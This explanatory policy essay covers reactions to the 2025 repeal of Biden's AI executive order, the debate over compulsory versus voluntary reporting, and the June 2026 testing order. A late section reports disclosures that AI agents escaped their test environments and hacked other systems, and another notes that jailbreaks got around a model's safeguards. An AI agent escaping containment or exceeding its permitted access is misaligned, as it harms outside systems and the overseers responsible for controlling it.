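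On the first day, Alondra Nelson, who had been acting head of the White House science office under Biden, called the revocation a "politically-motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" in the Center for American Progress's *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends" in the group's *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*. Weissman did not say what the companies had gained. Their direct savings were probably small, since the Commerce Department had never finished the reporting rule.

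Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, was calmer. She told the Associated Press that anyone could build on the agencies' reports and that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". In MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, she added that this work largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities for AI. Her view was reasonable about the reports but too hopeful about the guidance, since the EEOC took its AI documents offline about a week after the repeal.

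On 31 January, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the removal of the safeguards "irresponsible". EPIC (2025) mistakenly attributed the repeal to the 23 January order, a common error. It also argued that safety measures could stifle innovation only if developers were "fundamentally non-innovative". This argument is weak because paperwork can delay an inventive company too. EPIC's stronger argument was that nobody had shown that basic reporting had slowed the spread of AI.

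The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave evidence of AI bias to the major presidential campaigns in 2024. Its president, Damon Hewitt, hoped to persuade the new administration too, and the committee was trying to reach Trump's officials, according to Ryan in *The Threat That Unregulated AI Poses to Civil Rights and National Security*. When Ryan asked about AI bias, a member of Trump's staff replied only that it was early and "there is more to come".

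### Explanations for workers and employers

Akselrod and Venzke, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), expected that after the rollback more applicants would miss out on jobs because software ranked them below equally qualified people, and more families would lose benefits because a program wrongly flagged them for fraud. The withdrawn guidance could not have prevented all of these harms, but it told people that existing law might help them.

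Josh Boxerman of the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid workers, was more concerned about job quality. The rollback "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers", Boxerman said in The Guardian's *Trump’s Rollback of AI Guardrails Leaves US Workers at Real Risk*. He pointed to apps that undercut nurses' pay and to productivity pressure in Amazon warehouses. Much of this is legal, so losing the Labor Department's voluntary advice on job quality leaves workers with less to cite than losing advice on discrimination, which a statute still prohibits.

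The usual answer is that existing law still applies, and employment lawyers said so more clearly than officials did. Cooley described the deleted documents as the product of a "multiyear effort" to help employers use AI legally, and reminded employers that the laws had not changed. Experts gave employers much the same advice in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025).

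They were right about the law, but the complaint was that not everyone knows what it requires. A large employer can pay a firm like Cooley to explain it, but a small employer may not be able to, and a rejected applicant almost never can.

Supporters of the withdrawals can also argue that officials had used guidance to make policy without a vote. Adam Thierer raised a similar concern in 2024, warning that the 2023 order could lead to a regulatory regime Congress had never authorized. The EEOC's AI documents fit this argument fairly well, since the chair approved both without a vote of the commissioners. But the commission also removed them without a vote. Someone who objected to the procedure could have asked the commissioners to debate and adopt a better version.

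### Whether safeguards help AI spread

Many of the groups argued that people will not use AI they distrust. Nelson predicted that a public left unprotected from AI's harms would be "unable to take up the benefits" and cited surveys that put Americans among the most mistrustful people in the developed world. In its *Comment Letter*, the Greenlining Institute, which works for communities of color, called safeguards such as disparate-impact assessments the foundation for innovation.

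Administration officials said in a statement that Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and would stifle innovation (quoted in O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

Neither side had much evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) reported that federal agencies listed 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, three times as many as a year earlier. The increase suggests that the government was adopting AI quickly while Biden's rules were coming in, although agencies may only have kept better lists, and most of the safeguards did not take effect until December 2024.

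The argument about trust also works better for some products than for others. People who doubt a chatbot's medical advice can stop using it, so its maker has a reason to earn their confidence. Someone applying for a warehouse job cannot choose whether the employer screens applications with AI, and the employer, as the customer, may be satisfied with a tool that applicants hate. The case for safeguards on such tools rests mainly on fairness to the people being judged, whether or not the safeguards speed adoption.

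### Bias, neutrality and quotas

In January, Trump called for AI without ideological bias or "engineered social agendas". His July order on the government's language models turned this into "Unbiased AI Principles" of truthfulness and neutrality, according to the National Law Review.

In a July statement from The Leadership Conference (2025), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the group's technology center said "There is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. Montoya-Boyer also said the AI Action Plan recommended removing "any federal safeguards" against misinformation, discrimination or climate impacts. That overstated the plan, which called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a voluntary framework and did not change the civil-rights statutes.

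Those deletions still give some support to the charge that the administration was imposing its own view. The ACLU said the plan "pushes a political agenda". *The Trump AI Action Plan Is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objected to putting "partisan ideology into what should be neutral technical standards". A hospital or bank might want to manage misinformation whatever its politics, and the instruction singled out subjects that Trump's party had long complained about.

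Neutrality is hard to enforce without choosing a side. Suppose an agency asks a model why white families are more likely than Black families to own their homes, and the model mentions decades of discrimination by lenders. One official might call that accurate history, and another might call it an engineered social agenda. In 2024, Republican attorneys general feared that Biden's officials would steer models for partisan purposes. The civil-rights groups now had much the same fear about Trump's officials, who could steer models more directly by refusing to buy them.

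The dispute over disparate impact was sharper. Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability gave the Attorney General 30 days to report every regulation and guidance document that imposed it, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Dariely Rodriguez of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said Trump's orders were meant "to destroy the foundation of civil rights protections". The committee defended disparate impact as a tool for cases where discriminatory outcomes persist without explicit intent.

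The administration answered that judging employers by results pushes them to make decisions based on race, an argument the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out most fully in June 2026. Critics of disparate impact often call the result a quota. The risk is real, because an employer can meet the four-fifths rule by passing a few more people from the group with the lower selection rate, without checking whether its screen measures anything useful.

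But the law limits that response. In 1991, Congress banned employers from using different passing scores for different races, in the same act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Employers may also be able to defend a job-related test in court even if its results are unequal. The quota argument applies most strongly to employers who look at the ratio and ignore the rest of the law, perhaps because they want to avoid being sued at all. Clearer guidance might have discouraged them from doing so.

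### What the groups asked for and what they got

The Center for Democracy & Technology based its comments on the AI Action Plan largely on two orders from Trump's first term. The 2019 order told agencies to "foster public trust and confidence" in AI, and the 2020 order set nine principles for the government's use of it, including respect for civil rights. The center asked Trump to keep six practices that followed from them: risk assessment, testing, central oversight, privacy protection, public engagement and disclosure. It also wanted these practices applied to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which appeared to be using AI without such safeguards.

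About three weeks later, OMB issued new agency rules that partly matched these requests. The rules kept risk assessments, testing and chief AI officers, but weakened public consultation and no longer required notice of adverse decisions. The center had submitted its comments for the plan, so the overlap does not prove that they influenced OMB.

The new rules were better than some critics had feared. Akselrod and Venzke had written that Trump was "set to completely roll back" Biden's protections. When the rules came out, the ACLU welcomed the "several critical safeguards" they kept and criticized the loss of notice. Wildgen was harsher in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, written for the Leadership Conference, finding the memo strong in some areas but thinking its lack of explicit civil-rights instructions "opens the door for faulty and harmful AI".

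The action plan gave the groups less of what they wanted, but not all of them rejected it. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), which fights housing discrimination, praised parts of the plan, including those it saw as strengthening consumer protection and local workforce training. In March, it and other civil-rights groups had submitted joint comments thanking the White House for seeking public input (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2025).

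When the White House asked in September which federal rules hindered AI, the National Fair Housing Alliance and a coalition of 33 organizations disputed that civil-rights safeguards were "regulatory burdens" at all (*Civil Rights Coalition Urges the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, 2025). Some safeguards plainly are burdens, in the sense that testing software costs money. The coalition would have done better to argue that the protection was worth the cost.

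### The People's AI Action Plan

Days before the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, more than 90 organizations launched a rival, the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, announced the rival plan. The institute's co-directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official one. The backers included unions of teachers, service workers and screenwriters, as well as EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee and environmental groups. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* later put the number of signers above 100.

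Despite its name, the document was closer to a statement of aims than a plan. It called for shared prosperity, public well-being, sustainability and security, and left the "concrete pathways" to the separate work of its members. The lack of detail made it easier for a climate group and a screenwriters' union to sign on together, but gave officials no specific proposal to accept or reject. The document also came out only days before the White House published its own plan, too late to have much influence on it.

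The coalition went further than Biden on policing and immigration, where it said the authorities "routinely" violate people's rights. It wanted the people most affected by AI systems to have a say in decisions about where they are used, including "the decision that some AI technologies are never used at all".

Some defenders of Biden's policy had thought it too weak. Akselrod and Venzke called its measures "modest" and noted that they covered only some government uses of AI. The 2023 order had asked the Justice Department for a report on AI in criminal justice, which could not by itself stop police from using a tool. The Leadership Conference (2024) sent the department comments on the subject that May. Biden's OMB memorandum required tests and safeguards but exempted national security systems.

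Better testing would not satisfy everyone in the coalition. A face-recognition app that made equally few mistakes for every racial group could pass a discrimination test and still help agents track immigrants on a scale that some coalition members oppose. Restoring Biden's safeguards would not resolve that disagreement.

### Lawsuits and archives

In October 2025, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law sued on behalf of an organization that fights human trafficking over Trump's orders against diversity programs. The group also reported that a court reaffirmed a nationwide injunction that month in a case against a similar order.

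The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is much harder to challenge, because a president may cancel a predecessor's order and agencies can withdraw most guidance without public comment. A group could request records under the Freedom of Information Act to find out whether Trump's advisers told an agency to remove a document, but agencies can often withhold records of internal deliberations.

Two civil-rights groups host copies of the deleted EEOC guidance on their websites, so workers and their lawyers can still read it. However, the guidance no longer represents the commission's position, and managers are free to ignore it.

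### The turn to Congress and the states

The groups' clearest victory was the defeat of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. House Republicans had proposed the ban, and The Leadership Conference (2025) opposed it in a letter to a House subcommittee on 20 May 2025. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Advocates could not have won that vote alone, and The Leadership Conference acknowledged that state leaders from both parties had also objected.

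In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), EPIC complained that the July plan brought back elements of the ban on state AI laws through conditions on federal money. In December, after supporters had failed to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Wiley said in a statement from The Leadership Conference (2025) that the administration kept trying to revive its "failed block" on such laws. The Communications Workers of America, a union, called the order "a shameful attack on working families" (CWA).

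In *How Trump’s AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights*, published by Tech Policy Press, Leah Frazier criticized the theory that state bias laws make companies deceive consumers by altering truthful outputs. Frazier argued that the theory turned the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection power against consumers.

The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, took a different view. Its *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework* favored a single national approach and presented the order as an alternative to European caution, but warned that executive orders could not provide "the stable, long-term framework the country needs".

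Many of the order's opponents also wanted a federal law, but only a strong one. In *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Wiley rejected any ban on state and local rules while federal protections barely existed. On 2 December 2025, Senator Ed Markey and four House Democrats had introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in partnership with the committee (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2025). The bill is not known to have passed either chamber. In a joint letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, unions and technology groups asked Congress to act but warned against a "static, insufficient" framework that new workplace tools would soon make outdated.

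Labor groups put much of their effort into state policy. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, had praised the 2023 order as "pioneering" (AFL-CIO (2023)). In summer 2025 it set up a task force on state and local AI rules, and on 15 October it published principles for AI at work. By then, according to the AFL-CIO, all 50 states had considered AI measures and about 40 had passed some.

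The results for workers were mixed. California's legislature passed a bill to stop AI "robot-bosses" from firing people without human oversight, but Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Union leaders returned to Sacramento in 2026 to press for new protections, as the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes. Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination, which had come closer than most state laws to making the withdrawn federal advice binding. California and New York passed disclosure laws for the largest AI developers, but these do little to help applicants rejected by hiring software.

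Some unions have sought protection through their contracts instead. By April 2026, a Las Vegas union of casino and hotel workers had won limits on how employers could introduce AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Anne Lofaso, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, said in the article that such terms create political pressure to extend the rights to other workers. A contract also stays in force when the president changes. But most American workers have no union, and job applicants rejected by software are not yet part of the workforce a contract covers.

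## How AI safety researchers and advocates reacted

Some researchers and advocates worry mainly about severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. They had a narrower interest in the 2023 order than the civil-rights and labor groups did, and cared most about its requirement that developers report on their largest models. Most of them also responded more calmly to the repeal, partly because they disagreed about how much the order had achieved.

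### Views of the order before the repeal

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who considers advanced AI a possible threat to human survival, concluded in *On the Executive Order* (2023) that Executive Order 14110 "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all from within the government. He called the reports from developers the most important part of the order, but did not think they restricted anyone yet, since companies could do what they liked as long as they told the government. In a companion post, he described the reaction of people worried about AI as "cautious optimism".

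In *AI #91* (November 2024), Mowshowitz counted only two serious American efforts to make AI developers more transparent: the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047. The bill had already failed, and Trump had just won the election on a promise to repeal the order. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have "a lot of hope" if Trump kept the reporting requirements, and that losing them would be "pretty terrible".

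Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the AI Action Plan, had opposed SB 1047 but also wanted to keep the reports. In advice that Mowshowitz quoted, Ball said a new order should preserve the reporting duties for leading developers, biological models and large data centers, and raise the computing threshold over time. He thought repeal alone "does little", because the 2023 order had mostly started other federal work. He was more concerned about NIST's risk framework, which he called "comically overbroad", and feared that states were turning it into law. The plan he helped write in 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework but did not restore the reports.

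### The first week

On the day of the repeal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the move ended a requirement for developers to share safety-test results. In the same statement, executive director Eric Gastfriend nonetheless said Trump's AI policy had "a strong foundation" dating back to his first term (MacKenzie, *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*). Three days later, he called the replacement order "a placeholder" (MacKenzie, *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*).

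The group was more precise about the reports in its explainer, *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. It noted that Trump's freeze on new regulations had paused the unfinished reporting rule, and it doubted that the rule would survive Republican objections to using the Defense Production Act. It thought the repeal's immediate impact was limited. It also explained that the AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order, because the Commerce Department had created it under the department's own powers, and correctly predicted that the administration would rename the institute.

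The Center for AI Policy, which wanted AI safety legislation, did not condemn the repeal either. In *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025), it noted that Trump had left Biden's last AI measures alone and asked the new administration six questions. One was who would make sure large AI developers promptly report cyber incidents, as other operators of critical infrastructure do. Both groups hoped to influence Trump's policy, which may help explain their tone.

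Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the repeal. He told the Washington Examiner that Biden's order had created vague and burdensome rules and that regulating AI as a category was premature (*Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*, 2025). But he considered "some basic monitoring and oversight capacity" for the top laboratories essential to national security.

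These positions overlapped. Hammond and Ball wanted to remove much of the order but keep some visibility into the leading developers, which was the part Mowshowitz most feared losing. The strongest argument for repeal was the order's breadth. It covered discrimination, employment, patents and much else, whereas a short law on a few large companies would be easier to defend and enforce. But Trump repealed the order without such a law in place.

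The argument that little was lost is also well founded, since the Commerce Department could neither stop a training run nor check what developers told it. But the department had been about to receive regular reports, and after the repeal it could no longer expect them.

### The case for compulsory information

In October 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case for more openness in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They argued that the most advanced research now takes place inside a few companies that rarely publish it. Voters and legislators therefore do not know what the companies are building, and could pass harmful laws or fail to act when they should.

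Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures. A company would announce when one of its models first reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan, without revealing how. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety case (its argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe) with trade secrets removed. Finally, the law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo thought either legislation or voluntary commitments could achieve most of this.

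The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have addressed only some of their concerns. They feared that knowledge of very powerful systems might stay within the companies and "the upper echelon of the American government", and the rule's confidential reports would have informed officials but not the public.

Others argued that reports help people make better decisions even if they do not lead to new restrictions. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass expected that if developers shared safety information, they would manage risks better and policymakers would write more targeted rules. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* made a similar argument for requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, documents that describe a model and its tests. This is a useful answer to people who think the evidence for regulation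 is too thin, since companies hold much of that evidence.

By 2025, people who agreed on little else were calling for openness. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* named Ball, Kokotajlo and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among them. It also quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety work, as saying that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need by 2026 if its own forecasts were right. Outsiders could make that criticism only because Anthropic had published its forecasts and security commitments.

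The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses what to disclose. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has to justify in advance each item it wants to publish about a company's systems. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if a company responded to a voluntary standard with a safety policy that amounted to a joke. A careful company might tell the government about a dangerous model even if no law required it, but a careless one has more reason to stay silent.

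### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of a voluntary system can reply that direct access to a model is more useful than a written report. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that governments need to see how companies use computing power, but also that people learn much less from test results and descriptions than from using a model. Skilled federal testers might learn more from a week with a cooperative company's model than from a year of compulsory forms.

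Ball's main objection to early regulation was that it could be hard to undo. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that he worried about locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the future people wanted to avoid. The reporting rule's computing thresholds illustrate the risk, since they would have needed regular revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Mowshowitz had been unsure about this idea in 2024 because he saw the model as the source of the danger, but he withheld judgment until he saw the details.

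Compulsory reports also let officials pressure companies. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told the Washington Examiner that, in practice, Biden's approach had let agencies push developers to change their models before release. In 2026, Rumman Chowdhury, a former United States science envoy for AI, similarly feared that the Trump administration would use evaluations as a political tool. But officials can also abuse a voluntary system, especially if they control contracts that a company needs, whereas a published rule at least limits what they may ask for.

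### What voluntary arrangements revealed

Federal testers published useful findings about an American model before the repeal without relying on a compulsory rule. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks that required an AI agent to improve another machine-learning model, the upgraded model achieved 57% of the best human improvement, compared with 48% for the next best model tested. The American testers also found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases.

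The testing continued under Trump. By May 2026 the renamed institute, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The public saw little of this work. The CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center found in its August 2026 audit covered Chinese models. The government may therefore have stayed well informed about American models while the public became less informed.

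Voluntary testing was also slow to reach some companies. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. xAI had released Grok 3 about fifteen months earlier, and that model probably exceeded the rule's training threshold, which would have given Commerce a right to information about it. xAI could have shared that information privately without an agreement, but it did not have to.

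The arrangement also depends on one small agency, CAISI, having adequate funding and stable leadership. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, but the conservative America First Policy Institute still considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. That spring, officials removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment.

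The best evidence for voluntary disclosure is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, and gave it only to selected partners. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the government in court over the Pentagon dispute. No law required the warning, and a company that cared only about sales might not have published it.

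Under the reporting rule, the government would probably have learned sooner that Mythos was coming, but not what it could do. Anthropic could not have answered questions about the model's hacking abilities until it had tested them, and it might well have warned the public before it answered. Officials could still have used the early notice to arrange their own tests or decide who should get access to a dangerous model. In May 2026, when Mythos already existed, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was working "almost full-time" on such a process.

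### The agents that left their test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Developers build these environments so that an agent can attempt something risky, such as attacking a computer, without affecting real systems. Reuters reported the disclosures in December 2026, in an account of a Bloomberg story about European plans to investigate the companies.

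The disclosures give some support to voluntary reporting, because the companies themselves revealed the incidents. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents a company chose not to disclose, or whether it left out details that would help others prevent them.

The abandoned reporting duty would probably not have revealed either company's incidents earlier, because it set no deadline for reporting accidents. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment on 10 August and enters another company's server. The developer's next email to Commerce would be due on 15 October and would not have to mention the escape. If Commerce sent its questions on 1 November, the developer would have until 1 December to answer, almost four months after the incident. Even then, the developer might not mention the escape if it did not consider it a red-team result.

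The reporting duty might have given officials a more general warning. If a developer had reported that an earlier model could copy itself or exploit software flaws, officials could have asked how it planned to contain the next one. This would have helped only if someone at Commerce had read the answers closely and understood them. Rob van der Veer, an AI security specialist, offered Goldman more practical advice to test models but design the surrounding system "as if the model can still fail".

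A duty to report incidents would have been more useful here. The Center for AI Policy raised this gap in January 2025 when it asked about cyber incidents, and California's 2025 law partly fills it. If the agent's escape in the example met the law's definition of a serious incident, a report would be due in late August under the state's usual 15-day deadline. But the report would go to state officials, who may have no way to warn a victim in another state or country.

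Europe's experience suggests that compulsory powers can also fail to cover such incidents. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October 2026 how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. Commerce's proposal avoided that problem by applying to models from training onward, whether or not they were released.

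### Whether the June 2026 order was an adequate response

People who prefer to wait for a concrete risk can point to how quickly the White House acted after Mythos. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argued that sufficiently capable models force even governments that dislike regulation to respond. On 6 May 2026, Hassett proposed that developers prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and officials had finished its testing framework by 3 August, 89 days after Hassett's proposal.

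That is fast for a government, and the one advantage of the delay was that officials could focus on a danger a real model had demonstrated. The officials who drafted the 2023 order had to guess which abilities would matter and how much computing power would produce them.

Mowshowitz estimated in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. If so, a developer could finish another model while officials were still preparing their response to the last one. Officials also started late, because the administration had spent more than a year opposing the kind of oversight it now wanted. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described government review before release as a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

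The order also almost went unsigned. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump canceled the signing of a similar draft in May after Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it. When a policy depends on one person's decision, a few phone calls can stop it, even if the risk is already concrete. The version he signed cut the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30.

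Critics also objected that the order binds nobody. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already complained that AI companies were operating "on the honor system". Mowshowitz added that the order covers only cyberattacks, omits the theft of model weights, and does little about models that companies use internally. The order might therefore not cover an agent that escapes during a company's own tests.

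Mowshowitz, however, did not believe participation would really be voluntary. He expected every leading laboratory to take part because none could risk refusing the president, and he called the system a licensing requirement in practice. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models, which gave his view some support. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also describes a tension in the order, which rules out compulsory licensing while building much of what such a system would need.

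Ball opposed the order for related reasons. He thought it prepared the way for licensing, and he found the secrecy "egregious". Most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the government's rules covered the model they were training. He also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. The order does provide early access for hospitals and banks, which could protect people without changing the model.

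Hammond was glad the order existed but shared Ball's concern about secrecy. He wanted CAISI, a civilian agency, to run the tests. The National Security Agency could keep its own test questions private and let anyone submit a model. This would stop developers from training their models to pass but still let the public see the results. Neil Chilson, who had criticized the 2023 order in Congress, objected that the new order set no firm deadline for deciding whether it covered a model.

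Mowshowitz later argued that rules written before a crisis are harder to abuse. He thought the 2023 order included "some woke nonsense", but remembered a time when people debated how the government might misuse each clause of a proposal. The reporting rule, which had published thresholds and a month of public comment, fits that description fairly well. Under the 2026 order, officials set the threshold in secret. Ball's fear of locking in a bad policy also applies to such rushed rules, arguably more strongly.

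Ball himself had moved toward compulsory oversight by then. On 4 May 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former White House adviser on AI, wrote in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* that Washington lacked urgency. They asked Congress to require that independent experts audit developers' safety claims under government supervision. The Dossier quoted this passage in *The Federal AI Moat* and dismissed the proposal as regulatory capture by Anthropic. Trahan also wanted compulsory audits. After Trump signed the June order, Ted Cruz said it was Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk.

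Audits of this kind could have helped with the escaped agents in a way that the 2024 proposal and the June order would not. An auditor could inspect a test environment before anyone used it and, after an escape, check the company's account against its records.
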